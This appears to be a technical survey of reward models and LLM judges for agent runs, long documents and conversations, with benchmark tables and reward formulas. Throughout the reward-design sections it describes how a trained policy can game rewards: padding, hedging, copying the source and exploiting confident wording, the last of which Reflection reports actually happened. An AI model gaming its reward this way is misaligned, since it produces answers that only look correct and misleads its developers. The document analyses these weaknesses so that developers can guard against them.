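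Tang and colleagues used 13 general language models as judges. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average accuracy, 74.75%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 71.63%. Both models date from 2025, and their averages conceal large differences between faults:

| Fault in the rejected record | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Key facts missing from a document | 91–93% | 89% |
| Redundant or mistaken notes on a document | 48–53% | 49–55% |
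| Skipped updates in a conversation, wrong answer | 64–71% | 61–71% |
| Skipped updates in a conversation, right answer | 46–84% | 45–82% |

The high scores for missing facts don't necessarily show that judges check the notes. Tang and colleagues removed all the key facts, so the rejected record often ends by stating that no answer is possible, which a judge can spot from the ending alone. When both results were correct, judges tended to favour whichever record came first. The near-chance scores on redundant notes may also reflect pairs in which the difference hardly matters.

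Conversations were the hardest task for most models, and eleven of the thirteen averaged below 60% on them. The wide range in the last row of the table comes from two memory systems. Both leading models scored about 45% on records from the system that keeps plain summaries, and over 80% on records from the one that labels each entry with topics such as "personal-communication". The systems differ in other ways, but adding the labels raised accuracy by 12 to 15 points in a direct test with four other models. Labelling entries by topic is therefore an easy improvement for a developer who uses summaries.

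The effect of length varied by model. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 65.4% at 8,000 tokens to 35.8% at 128,000, although unreadable outputs may account for some of the drop. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.9% at 8,000 tokens, 79.7% at 16,000 and 68.8% at 128,000. Its score was probably lower at 8,000 tokens than at 16,000 because of the mix of tasks, since one of the hard redundant-note settings supplies 24% of the pairs at 8,000 tokens and 9% at 16,000.

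These judges also had the original text. A reward model that receives only the summary can't check it against the original, so it is likely to be less accurate at detecting lost facts.

### How often a shorter record changes the verdict

In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) hid parts of existing agent runs and checked whether judges still reached the same verdict. They used seven models and four benchmarks, which cover single steps, safety, choices between two runs, and attacks hidden in tool results. They shortened each record in three ways: presenting several tool calls as one larger action, presenting part of the work as done by a second agent, and replacing early history with a marker while keeping recent events.

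Of the verdicts that were correct on the full record, 31.0% became wrong or missing when tool calls were merged, 30.9% when work was attributed to another agent, and 20.3% when early history was removed. The failures depended heavily on the judge's procedure. For merged tool calls, they were:

| Procedure | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| First decide whether the evidence is sufficient, and abstain if not | 10.6% | 24.0% |
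| Request the hidden part if necessary | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Decide whether the evidence is sufficient, then review that decision | 9.4% | 39.9% |

Judging directly has the lowest total of failures, but nearly all of them are wrong verdicts, which a developer can't see. On the two benchmarks with pass/fail or safe/unsafe labels, direct judges were also more likely to pass a bad run than to reject a good one, and passing bad runs is the more harmful error for a developer who filters runs for training data. They passed 41.3% of the bad runs that they had correctly rejected on the full record, and rejected only 6.6% of the good runs that they had correctly passed. This makes sense if the evidence against a run lies in a few steps and the rest looks fine.

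A missing verdict, by contrast, can prompt the developer to run the judge again on the full record. Restoring the hidden part corrected 85.5% of all failures and spoiled only 5.2% of the verdicts that had not failed. Letting the judge decide whether to request the hidden part worked less well, as judges requested it in only 37.4% of cases. The extra review did more harm than good. It corrected 8.7% of first verdicts that were wrong or missing but spoiled 28.5% of those that were right.

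The 31% figure overstates the loss of accuracy because it doesn't count verdicts that were wrong on the full record but right on the shortened one. Some verdicts were also unstable, since asking again with the same shortened record corrected 23–33% of the failures in a smaller test with two models. In that test, restoring only the names of the actions and tools corrected 34–54%, and restoring everything corrected 74–83%. A log that lists tool calls without their arguments and results therefore omits much of the information a judge needs.

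Sheshanarayana and Goli replaced the hidden material with markers, so their results apply most directly to truncation and to tools or agents whose internal work isn't recorded. Replacing the material with a well-written summary instead might preserve more correct verdicts, but an inaccurate summary could mislead a judge that would otherwise have abstained.

### Matching the input to the fault

The input has to include whatever would differ between a good run and a faulty one:

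| Fault to catch | What the judge needs | What to ask or watch for |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops early or leaves the request unresolved | Request and reply | The judge may flag many correct replies |
| The reply claims something that didn't happen | Reply and all relevant tool results | Ask about each claim separately |
| The agent skips a check or uses the wrong amount | Every tool call, with arguments and results | Tell the judge to check each step, or use a program |
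| The agent breaks a constraint from early in a conversation | Full history, or a summary known to keep the constraint | Don't keep only recent turns |
| An action on screen has no effect | Screens before and after the action | Base the log on the screens, not on the agent's account |

For short runs, showing the judge the full record is the sensible default because it takes little extra compute. For long runs, or when comparing many candidates, a log of actions and their results is a reasonable first input, provided the developer stores the full record and links each log entry to the original step. The judge should be able to answer that the evidence is insufficient, and a program should then supply the missing steps.

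A developer can test the choice of input by planting the relevant faults in a few hundred correct runs and measuring the judge's paired discrimination with each input. If the judge scores 0.9 on skipped checks with a log and 0.92 with the full record, the log is probably good enough for that fault. If it scores 0.3 with the log, it needs more of the record, even if its recall is high.

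## Answers about long documents: how accuracy falls with length

A long document, such as an 80-page lease, is harder to shorten than an agent run because the developer usually doesn't know which page holds the evidence. The simplest input is therefore the whole document followed by the answers. Long-RewardBench, which Tang and colleagues released in October 2025, tests reward models on such inputs, up to 128,000 tokens long.

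### What Long-RewardBench contains

The benchmark has 1,900 items, each with a question, a long context, two to four answers and a correct verdict. In 1,000 items, the reward model picks the better of two answers. In the other 900, it ranks two, three or four answers, with 300 items for each number of answers. The 1,000 pairs in the first group cover seven tasks: questions about long documents (240 pairs), summaries (200), learning from examples in the context (160), safety (140), citations (100), code (100) and mathematics (60).

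Tang and colleagues took questions from existing datasets and had several language models answer them. They scored the answers with an automatic metric for each task, such as ROUGE-L for summaries, and based the labels on these scores. In half of the pairs, one model wrote both answers, and the team made one answer worse by changing the model's input, for example by cutting 4,000 to 32,000 tokens from the context or adding thousands of tokens of irrelevant text.

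The labels therefore inherit the metrics' errors, which can be large for ROUGE-L. The degraded answers may also be vague, because the model that wrote them never saw the relevant page, and a reward model could then score them lower without reading the document. Running the test with the documents removed would show how often a reward model can do this.

### The apparent collapse at 4,000 tokens

In a preliminary study, Tang and colleagues tested four judges on questions about a single document and on synthetic reasoning tasks, with 150 pairs in each of seven length intervals. Two judges were general models (Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B) and two were generative reward models (Skywork-Critic 70B and Selene-1-Mini 8B). Below 1,000 tokens, Skywork-Critic was right on nearly 100% of the document questions. At 4,000 tokens all four judges scored below 50%, and none consistently exceeded 50% at greater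 lengths. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on the reasoning tasks at 128,000 tokens. The team calls the judgements from 4,000 tokens upwards near-random.

The 0% doesn't fit that description. By far the most likely explanation is that the outputs contained no usable verdict and were counted as wrong. A judge that guessed would get about 75 of 150 pairs right, and its chance of getting none right is 1 in 2^150. A judge that always chose the wrong answer would need a reliable way to tell the two answers apart.

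The published scoring rule gives one point for a correct choice and none for an incorrect one. Neither the rule nor the evaluation instructions that Tang and colleagues posted with their code mentions missing verdicts. But the paper attributes below-chance scores in its main results to "severe format misalignment", which implies that unusable outputs earned nothing.

A later paper, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), tested newer models on 243 of the Long-RewardBench pairs and counted unanswered items as wrong. Two of the models, d1-ultra and Microsoft Decision-1, have context windows of 32,000 tokens, and both scored 0% at 64,000 tokens. Their overall scores of 45.9% and 45.5% misleadingly suggest guessing, since they were right on 73.8% and 70.4% of the pairs they answered.

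The main Long-RewardBench results, which cover all seven tasks, don't show a general collapse at 4,000 tokens either. Pairwise accuracy (%) by context length was:

| Judge | 4K | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 57.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4 | 59.6 | 69.8 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4 | 27.4 | 19.0 | 0.8 |
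| Gemma 2 27B | 44.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemma 2 has a context window of 8,192 tokens, so its zeros almost certainly reflect inputs that didn't fit. Con-J, a generative reward model with a 32,000-token window, has the same problem at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.3 accepts 128,000 tokens, so its decline has another cause. At that length, 27% of its outputs were unusable if it guessed on the rest, or 44% if it got 65% of the rest right. Llama 3.3 also did badly at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens in MemoryRewardBench, but Tang and colleagues found that most judges stayed above 50% accuracy up to 64,000.

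Judges make some errors even when the whole prompt fits into their context window. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that judges were more accurate on prompts that fitted, but most of them still did worse on those prompts than the best model.

The mix of items changes with length, so the rise in Gemini's and Qwen's scores at 128,000 tokens doesn't mean that longer documents are easier to judge. Across the whole benchmark, summaries and safety questions make up 60% of the items at 4,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, there are no safety questions, and questions about a single document make up 45% of the items. Gemini scored only 37.9% on safety, which lowers its results at the shorter lengths.

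### Overall scores and what counts as chance

The next table gives accuracy (%) over all lengths. The column for all pairs weights each task by its number of pairs.

| Reward model | All pairs | Rankings of 2 / 3 / 4 answers | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, as published | 50 | 50 / 16.7 / 4.2 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59 | 39.1 / 14.4 / 8.6 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63 | 27.3 / 18.9 / 11.2 | 42.7 |
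| Llama 3.3 70B | 54 | 29.7 / 18.3 / 11.6 | 37.8 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 56 | 0 / 0.1 / 0 | 29.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (scalar) | 72 | 41.0 / 20.3 / 16.2 | 50.1 |

Gemini and Qwen appear to do slightly better than chance overall, but the published chance level may be too low. It assumes that a ranking counts only if the whole order is right, so a guess at the order of four answers succeeds once in 24 times. The paper's appendix describes a more generous rule, which gives credit for each answer in its correct place. A random order puts one answer in the right place on average, so guessing would earn 50%, 33.3% and 25% on rankings of two, three and four answers:

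`chance = (1000 × 50% + 300 × (50% + 33.3% + 25%)) / 1900 = 43.4%`

If Tang and colleagues applied this rule, both models scored below chance on the whole benchmark, even though both beat chance on pairs.

The pairs are more informative than the rankings. Skywork-Critic, a model built to choose between two answers, scored almost nothing on rankings, which suggests that it rarely produced one in the required form. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a scalar reward model, so it can't make formatting errors. It got 72% of pairs right without any special long-document training, well ahead of Gemini and Qwen. Yet in the ranking half it ordered two answers correctly only 41% of the time, although the task is the same. Either the ranking labels are less reliable or the ranking items contain some feature that misleads the model.

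Huang, He and colleagues (2026) also found evidence for scalar models. In *Long-form RewardBench*, classifiers generalised better than generative reward models trained on the same data, but the benchmark tests long answers rather than long source documents. Answer length affects accuracy less regularly than document length does. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), judges were less accurate on longer outputs in some datasets and more accurate in others.

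Tang and colleagues found two common failures in the generative judges' outputs. Sometimes a judge broke the required format or ignored the document. Other times its explanation contradicted its verdict, as when a judge might explain that the lease requires 90 days and then choose the answer that says 60. The team infers that the judges can evaluate such answers but fail to follow the instructions or to reach a verdict that matches their reasoning. A developer can catch some of the contradictions by having a second model check that the verdict follows from the explanation.

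### Why a larger context window gained little

Extending a reward model's context window lets it accept longer documents. Tang and colleagues tried two ways of extending Con-J's window from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

The first method, YaRN, changes how the model represents position. Many language models encode a token's position by rotating parts of its internal representation, with larger angles for later positions. A model trained on 32,000 tokens has not been trained on the angles for position 100,000. YaRN slows some of the rotations so that later positions stay within the range used in training, and it needs no further training. The second method was to fine-tune the reward model on preference pairs padded or cut to the target length.

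Both methods somewhat improved accuracy on long inputs but significantly lowered it on RewardBench, which has short inputs. At 128,000 tokens, the extended models also showed a strong length-related bias.

These methods let the model accept a long document but don't train it to check an answer against one. Padding contains no evidence to find, and cutting a document can remove the evidence, so the fine-tuning gave the model little practice at the task. YaRN also changes the rotations that the model learned to use on short inputs, which probably explains some of the loss on those inputs. Llama 3.3's results also suggest that accepting a long document is not enough, since its window was already large enough. The same team got much better results with training examples whose verdicts depend on the document.

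### Missing the evidence, or reasoning worse with it

A judge that chooses the wrong answer about the lease may have missed the amendment on page 74, or it may have found the amendment and reasoned badly about it.

Some evidence supports the first cause. Tang and colleagues compared the tokens a model attended to with those that most influenced its output, and found that it attended too little to the influential ones. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on questions about long texts. All three were least accurate when the supporting sentence was near the middle of the text. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge also has to find the supporting sentence.

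Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) isolated the second cause in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and coding, put the facts at the start and the question at the end, and filled the gap with up to 30,000 tokens of essays. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy at solving the problems fell by 24.2%.

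The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces, and then masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. The only remaining difference from the short problem was the distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy still fell 19.6 points from 86.1% on mathematics and 21.1 points from 62.8% on general knowledge. Accuracy also fell, by up to 20%, when the facts were right next to the question and 30,000 spaces came before both. The team suspects that the models acquired a bias towards certain positions in training.

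The masking experiments used only two models, both small and now old. Larger models mostly lost less accuracy when the team inserted spaces. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points, and Gemini 2.0 improved on mathematics. However, a Claude model lost 67.6 points on general knowledge at the greatest length.

If length itself lowers accuracy, a shorter second input should help. Du and colleagues had models copy out the relevant passages and then solve the problem from those alone. On mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a harder set of questions about documents. A judge could likewise copy out the lease's notice clauses and compare both answers with them. But if it copies the clause on page 12 and misses the amendment on page 74, it will favour the wrong answer and have no further chance to correct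 the mistake.

A developer who knows which passage settles each test pair can separate the errors a judge makes by overlooking the evidence from those caused by the length of the input. The developer can test the judge on the passage alone, on the full document, and on the full document with the passage repeated just before the answers. Suppose the accuracies are 90%, 70% and 84%. Repeating the passage recovers 14 of the 20 points lost, and the judge was probably losing those by overlooking the evidence. The other 6 points are lost because the input is long.

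### Newer models

Subramanian provides the most recent results on Long-RewardBench. Besides general language models used as judges, the study tested decision models, which choose between given options in a single pass without writing any text. Accuracy (%) on the 216 pairs short enough for the smallest of the models below was:

| Judge | 4K (59 pairs) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
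| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 |
| Kev-4B (decision model) | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 |

GPT-5.6 shows no clear decline with length, but each figure in the table has a margin of error of roughly 9 to 15 points, so a moderate decline could go unnoticed. Kev-4B's drop of about 20 points between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens is large enough to be convincing despite that margin. Only nine of the 216 pairs are about 64,000 tokens long, and none are longer. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's score on all 243 pairs only slightly, from 81.3% to 82.7%.

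The results for Opus 5.5 give reason to doubt some of the labels. It scored 94.7% on the short pairs of JudgeBench, against 84.4% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but only 71.8% on the 243 long pairs, against 81.3%. Opus may be worse at judging answers about long documents. An automatic metric may also have mislabelled some of the long pairs, so that correct judgments by Opus count as errors. People could help settle this by checking the pairs on which the two models disagree.

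Other recent tests show that long inputs are still difficult for models. In *General Decision Models*, Jev's accuracy on questions about documents was 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% at around 20,000. *LRBench and Judge-R1* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of over 100,000 examples from medicine, law and academic review, on which leading LLM judges struggled to spot subtle reasoning errors in long contexts.

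*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) found that most specialised reward models, like most open-weight models, scored only slightly above chance at judging whether answers fit a supplied text. Many favoured shorter answers, and they often preferred an attempted answer to an admission that the text didn't contain one. If the tenant's lease didn't specify a notice period, such a model might reward an answer that invented one.

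A strong general model such as GPT-5.6 is therefore a reasonable first choice of judge for documents of up to about 32,000 tokens. Subramanian suggests retrieving the relevant passages before giving a long input to a smaller decision model. The benchmark results at 128,000 tokens come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so a developer working with documents of that length should test current models on them.

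## Answers about long documents: building a reward that checks the source

A judge model that reads an 80-page lease and compares two answers in one pass makes too many mistakes to be a dependable training signal. A developer can instead split the judge's task into smaller ones, train a reward model on long inputs, or use questions whose answers a program can check. The policy can still find ways to score well with a bad answer under each of these rewards.

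### Splitting the judgement

*LongReward* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) averages four scores, each from 0 to 10. The judge scores helpfulness and logicality from the question and answer alone, since it doesn't need the lease to see whether an answer addresses the tenant's question or contradicts itself. To score faithfulness (whether the document supports the answer) and completeness (whether the answer covers everything relevant in the document), the judge also needs the source, which it reads in pieces.

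To score faithfulness, the judge first lists the answer's factual statements, leaving out introductory phrases, summaries and conclusions drawn from earlier sentences. For each statement, a search retrieves the five most similar passages of 128 tokens. The judge then rates the support for the statement as full (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0), and the score is 10 times the average:

`faithfulness = 10 × (a_1 + a_2 + ... + a_n) / n`

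Suppose an answer about the lease makes four statements. The first two say that the tenant must give 90 days' notice and that an amendment replaced the earlier 60-day period. The lease supports both, so they score 1 each. The third says the notice must be in writing and sent by registered post, but the lease only requires writing, so it scores 0.5. The fourth says late notice forfeits the deposit, which the lease never mentions, so it scores 0. Faithfulness is 10 × 2.5 / 4 = 6.25. If the other three scores are 9, 10 and 8, the reward is the average of all four, 8.3.

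To score completeness, the judge reads the document in 4,096-token chunks and extracts whatever is relevant to the question. It then compares the answer with the extracts. A 64,000-token document takes 16 extraction calls, and the rest of the scoring takes about 14 more for an answer with ten statements. The extracts don't depend on the answer, so a developer can reuse them to score other answers to the same question.

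Zhang and colleagues used GLM-4 as the judge. They sampled ten answers to each question from a policy and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The average score on long-document tasks, rated by GPT-4o, rose from 55.0 to 59.9 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 56.6 to 62.1 for GLM-4 9B. Part of this gain didn't require the document, since pairs chosen by an ordinary reward model that saw only the question and answer raised the scores to 56.2 and 59.9.

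Splitting the task made the judge more accurate. The four-part reward agreed with human labels on 66.2% of 464 answer pairs. When GLM-4 read the whole document and both answers together, it agreed on 57.1%, about the same as the reward model that never saw the document (58.3%). Removing either the faithfulness or the completeness score lowered agreement to 57.8%, and removing either of the other two scores lowered it to about 63%. GLM-4 is an old model, and a current judge may gain less from the split.

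Retrieval may miss the amendment on page 74, but the completeness check can catch this because it covers every page. Retrieval also works badly for true statements about what a document lacks, such as "the lease doesn't mention pets", since no passage states this directly.

A policy could exploit the faithfulness score by writing one safe sentence, such as "The lease contains a notice clause", which scores 10. The helpfulness and completeness scores guard against this, but they offer less protection against padding, where a policy adds many easily supported statements to dilute the penalty for an unsupported one. In an answer with n statements, each unsupported statement lowers the overall reward by 2.5/n points, which is 0.63 when there are four statements but only 0.13 when there are twenty.

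The trained policies wrote longer answers. Llama's average rose from 21.8 facts per answer to 32.9, and the share of facts that were supported rose slightly, from 91.9% to 92.9%. That implies that unsupported facts per answer also rose, from about 1.8 to 2.3. A developer who cares about the number of false statements should therefore penalise each one by a fixed amount.

A policy could also present an invented fact as a conclusion ("so you would lose your deposit"). The faithfulness check may skip it, and the logicality judge doesn't have the lease. The faithfulness check should therefore cover any conclusion that adds a new fact.

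### Training a reward model on long documents

Splitting the judgement takes dozens of calls per answer. Tang and colleagues instead trained reward models to judge an answer against the full document in a single pass. Their method, LongRM, has two stages.

The first stage produces verdicts that are more reliable than a judge could give on the full text:

1. Find the passages that matter for the judgement and set the rest aside.
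2. Have a strong model judge the answers using only those passages.
3. Put the other passages back until the document reaches the target length, up to 128,000 tokens.
4. Train the reward model to give the strong model's judgement when it reads the long version.

The later steps depend on step 1. If step 1 misses the amendment, the strong model may approve the wrong answer and step 3 may then put the amendment back, which would teach the reward model to ignore it.

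The second stage addresses explanations that contradict their verdicts. Several strong models score each answer separately and explain their scores. A vote among them selects a judgement that fits the consensus as the winner and judgements that don't as losers. The reward model then learns to prefer the winner. Let p be the average log-probability per token that the reward model gives to a judgement. With one winner and two losers, the loss is:

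`loss = −log sigmoid(β × [p(winner) − average p(losers)] − γ)`

The loss falls as the winning judgement becomes more likely than the losing ones. Averaging log-probabilities per token stops length alone from deciding the comparison. β scales the winner's lead, and the margin γ is then subtracted, so a narrow lead still gives a relatively high loss. With β = 2.5 and γ = 0.5, a winner at −0.4 per token and losers averaging −0.9 give a loss of 0.39.

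Those values come from the paper's appendix. The main text swaps them, but the appendix is more plausible. With the main text's values, β = 0.5 and γ = 2.5, each token of the winner would have to be about 150 times as likely as each token of the losers just to bring the loss down to 0.69.

Training took up to 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after.

| Reward model | Whole Long-RewardBench | Pairs only | RewardBench (short inputs) |
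|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 → 43.9 | 40.9 → 60.6 | 81.5 → 78.1 |
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 27.5 → 43.7 | 40.2 → 59.1 | 84.4 → 84.3 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B (scalar) | 47.6 → 50.5 | 56.2 → 58.8 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (scalar) | 50.1 → 52.4 | 71.9 → 72.1 | – |

The two generative models improved a lot, but much of the gain probably came from learning to return a usable verdict on long inputs. Con-J's accuracy on pairs didn't change at 4,000 tokens (65.4%) and hardly changed at 8,000 (55.0% to 55.4%). At 128,000 tokens, far beyond its original window, it rose from 0.8% to 73.9%. For Qwen3-8B, a drop in unusable outputs from a third before training to none afterwards could explain the whole gain on pairs. Developers need usable verdicts, but these results are weak evidence that the models became better at checking answers against a source.

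Tang and colleagues mixed ordinary preference data into the training to prevent accuracy losses on short inputs. Con-J kept its accuracy on these inputs, but Qwen3-8B lost 3.4 points.

The method transferred only weakly to scalar reward models, which Tang and colleagues trained on the same kind of data with the Bradley-Terry loss. Skywork-Reward-V2's score rose from 64.6% to 74.2% on questions about documents, but fell from 80.5% to 73.5% on summaries and from 59.3% to 52.1% on safety. Even without this training, Skywork-Reward-V2 scored well above both generative models on pairwise comparisons.

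Tang and colleagues also used the trained Con-J to choose between two answers to each of 4,000 prompts, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the chosen answers. Llama's average score on a long-document benchmark rose from 35.0 to 35.9. When the original Con-J chose the answers, the average fell to 34.6.

Picking one of two answers applies little optimization pressure to a reward model, so this experiment is weak evidence of how LongRM would hold up in reinforcement learning. A policy could learn to exploit a preference for a certain length or a confident tone, and a single verdict wouldn't show which claims the reward model had checked. The second stage doesn't prevent this, since an explanation can agree with a wrong verdict. A separate judge could help by checking the claims in a sample of the highest-scoring answers during training.

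### Asking a short question of the long answer

If a developer knows the correct short answer to a question, a program can help check a long answer without a judge reading the source. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built 10,000 questions with known short answers from facts in Wikidata, a public database. GPT-4o wrote a passage and a question around each fact or chain of facts, so the correct answer came from the database.

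The policy reads the passage and writes some reasoning, a long answer in full sentences and a short answer of a few words. It can earn three rewards of 1 point each. It earns the first if the short answer exactly matches the known one, and the second if it uses the required format. For the third, called the proxy reward, the developer replaces the passage with the long answer and has the model answer the question again. The long answer earns the point if the model's new short answer is correct.

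In the lease example, the model would receive only the policy's long answer and the question "How many days' notice must the tenant give?" If the answer explains the amendment, the model can reply "90 days" and the answer earns the point. A vague answer, or one that relies on page 12, earns nothing. The check takes the same amount of compute for an 80-page lease as for a one-page letter, because the model doesn't reread the source.

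According to a fact-checking model, every statement was supported in 64.2% of Llama 3 8B's news summaries before training and 74.4% after. For long answers to questions, the share rose from 58.5% to 64.9%. When Si and colleagues trained on short answers alone, the policy began copying fragments. Asked to summarise an article about a struggling comedy club, it wrote "Comedy clubs". Its quality rating on long outputs was 23.5, compared with 79.7 for the full method and 64.3 before training.

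The proxy reward checks only one fact. An answer that gives 90 days and then invents a deposit penalty still leads the model to "90 days", so it earns the full reward. Asking several short questions about each document would cover more of the answer, but invented claims outside those questions would still not lower the reward.

A policy could also copy the entire passage into its long answer. Si and colleagues tried adding a length reward to prevent this, but it made no significant difference to performance. A third risk is that the model answers from memory and ignores the text. Half of the training passages therefore contain false statements about the world, so that a remembered answer is wrong.

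The training inputs were at most 1,024 tokens long. Si and colleagues also found gains on three Chinese datasets from a long-document benchmark, including a rise from 42.2 to 65.2 on meeting summaries. Whether the gains extend to documents of 100,000 tokens is still unknown.

### Checking every claim

Open-ended requests, such as summarising a tenant's obligations, have no single short correct answer. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses LLM judges to assess such answers, and counts an answer as accurate only if the source supports every claim that needs support. The invented deposit penalty would therefore fail the whole answer about the lease. The benchmark's documents are up to 32,000 tokens long but average only 2,500.

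This rule removes the benefit of padding but rewards brevity. If each claim has a 98% chance of being supported, an answer with five claims passes 90% of the time and one with twenty passes 67%. Under the averaged score in LongReward, both answers would score 9.8 out of 10 on average. A policy trained on the strict rule alone would therefore learn to make few claims.

To guard against this, Jacovi and colleagues also judge whether the answer adequately addresses the request. An answer that doesn't is counted as inaccurate, even if everything it says is true. In one of their examples, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the answer says only that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later version with newer judges, keeps this rule.

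The judges made many errors. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts for each of three models on answers that people had labelled, and kept the best prompt for each model:

| Judge | Unsupported answers it passed | Supported answers it failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |

Only a few dozen of the answers were unsupported, so the first column is imprecise. These judges date from 2024, and current ones should do better. But during training, the policy will come to make more of the false claims that the judge tends to miss.

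If the three judges' errors were independent, which is unlikely, requiring all three to approve an answer would approve only 8% of unsupported answers but reject 30% of supported ones. A stricter prompt involves a similar trade-off. Telling GPT-4o to double-check its verdict reduced the share of unsupported answers it approved to 18%, but it then rejected 39% of supported ones.

Another option is to train the claim checker. *Veri-R1* (2025) rewards a checker for correctly labelling a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and for retrieving the right evidence. The evidence reward makes it harder for the checker to score well by guessing.

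*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection adapted the FACTS rubric to train Beam, a large open-weight model. Reflection made long inputs by putting 2 to 40 documents on the same topic into one context. It then generated requests that require combining the documents, for example by comparing several of them or chaining four to seven steps of retrieval and calculation. One judge uses a reference answer to help check that the response addresses every part of the request. The reference shows what a full answer would contain, which makes evasion harder. A second judge checks every claim against the documents.

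Because judges become less reliable as the context grows, Reflection added tasks that need no judge. For each task, an SQL database query computes the correct answer and identifies the facts behind it. The pipeline then turns those facts into documents and mixes in irrelevant ones. A developer could build a similar task from a table of 200 leases by asking which lease with a notice period over 60 days has the highest rent. A program can check the answer however long the context is, but only if the answer is short, so these tasks complement the claim judge.

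After training on both kinds of task, Beam scored 67% on LongBench-v2, a test of long-document understanding on which human experts scored 50.1%. Training also covered many other skills, so the score doesn't show how much these two rewards contributed.

A policy can also exploit a claim judge by hedging, since "late notice may affect your deposit" is hard to refute. Reflection had a related problem when it trained Beam to answer factual questions from memory. It first used five reward levels that distinguished confident from hedged answers, but the judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. Reflection switched to a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer, and had the judge treat hedged answers as declining. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the policy is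 more than 50% likely to be right.

With one change, the same scheme could work for documents. It should give the full point to an answer that correctly says the information is missing, for example that the lease contains no notice period.

For questions with a known short answer, a programmatic check is the most dependable of these rewards because the policy can't sway it with persuasive wording. For open-ended requests, the broadest check combines a claim judge with a judge of whether the answer meets the request. If the documents are long, reading the source in pieces is worth the extra model calls. A trained scalar model such as Skywork-Reward-V2 needs much less compute and can narrow down a large set of candidates first.

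Developers can test any of these rewards before training by planting faults in copies of a good answer, as they can with agent runs. One copy adds a single invented claim, another puts that claim among twenty true ones, a third hedges it, and a fourth replaces the answer with something true but vague. If the reward doesn't score each copy below the original, the policy is likely to learn to exploit that weakness.

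## Conversations: training a reward model to judge more than the last reply

A conversation differs from a fixed document, such as a lease, because the assistant's own replies become part of the context for later ones. Each new reply must avoid contradicting earlier replies, keep to constraints the user set earlier, and use what the user has already said.

Language models often fail at this. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), the average accuracy of eight models fell by 36 percentage points when the user gave the details of a task over several messages instead of one. It fell by another 4 points when the user added a clarification that changed nothing, and by 8 when the user considered a change and then rejected it. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports that models also tend to lose track of constraints that don't stand out, and to mistake a reference to something much earlier in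 the conversation for a reference to something recent.

A reward model has to notice such failures and recognise when a constraint no longer applies. If the guest with a nut allergy cancels, the assistant can suggest walnuts again. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraint following, therefore checks each reply against all the constraints active at that turn.

### Scoring the last reply, the average or the whole conversation

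Suppose a user planning a dinner mentions in the first message that one guest is allergic to nuts. The user then asks for a starter, a main course, a wine and a cooking schedule. In conversation A, the assistant suggests pasta with walnut pesto as the main course, and in conversation B, pasta with lemon and ricotta. The other replies are equally good, and both conversations end with a clear schedule that lists only when to start each course.

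A reward model that gives 8 out of 10 to a good reply and 2 to the pesto might produce these scores:

| What the reward model scores | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
| The last reply only | 8 | 8 |
| Each reply, then the average | 6.5 | 8 |
| The whole conversation at once | 2 | 8 |

The last-reply score doesn't reflect the broken constraint because both schedules are fine. Even if the reward model reads the earlier messages, it may not score A lower, since training pairs with a shared history don't train it to compare histories.

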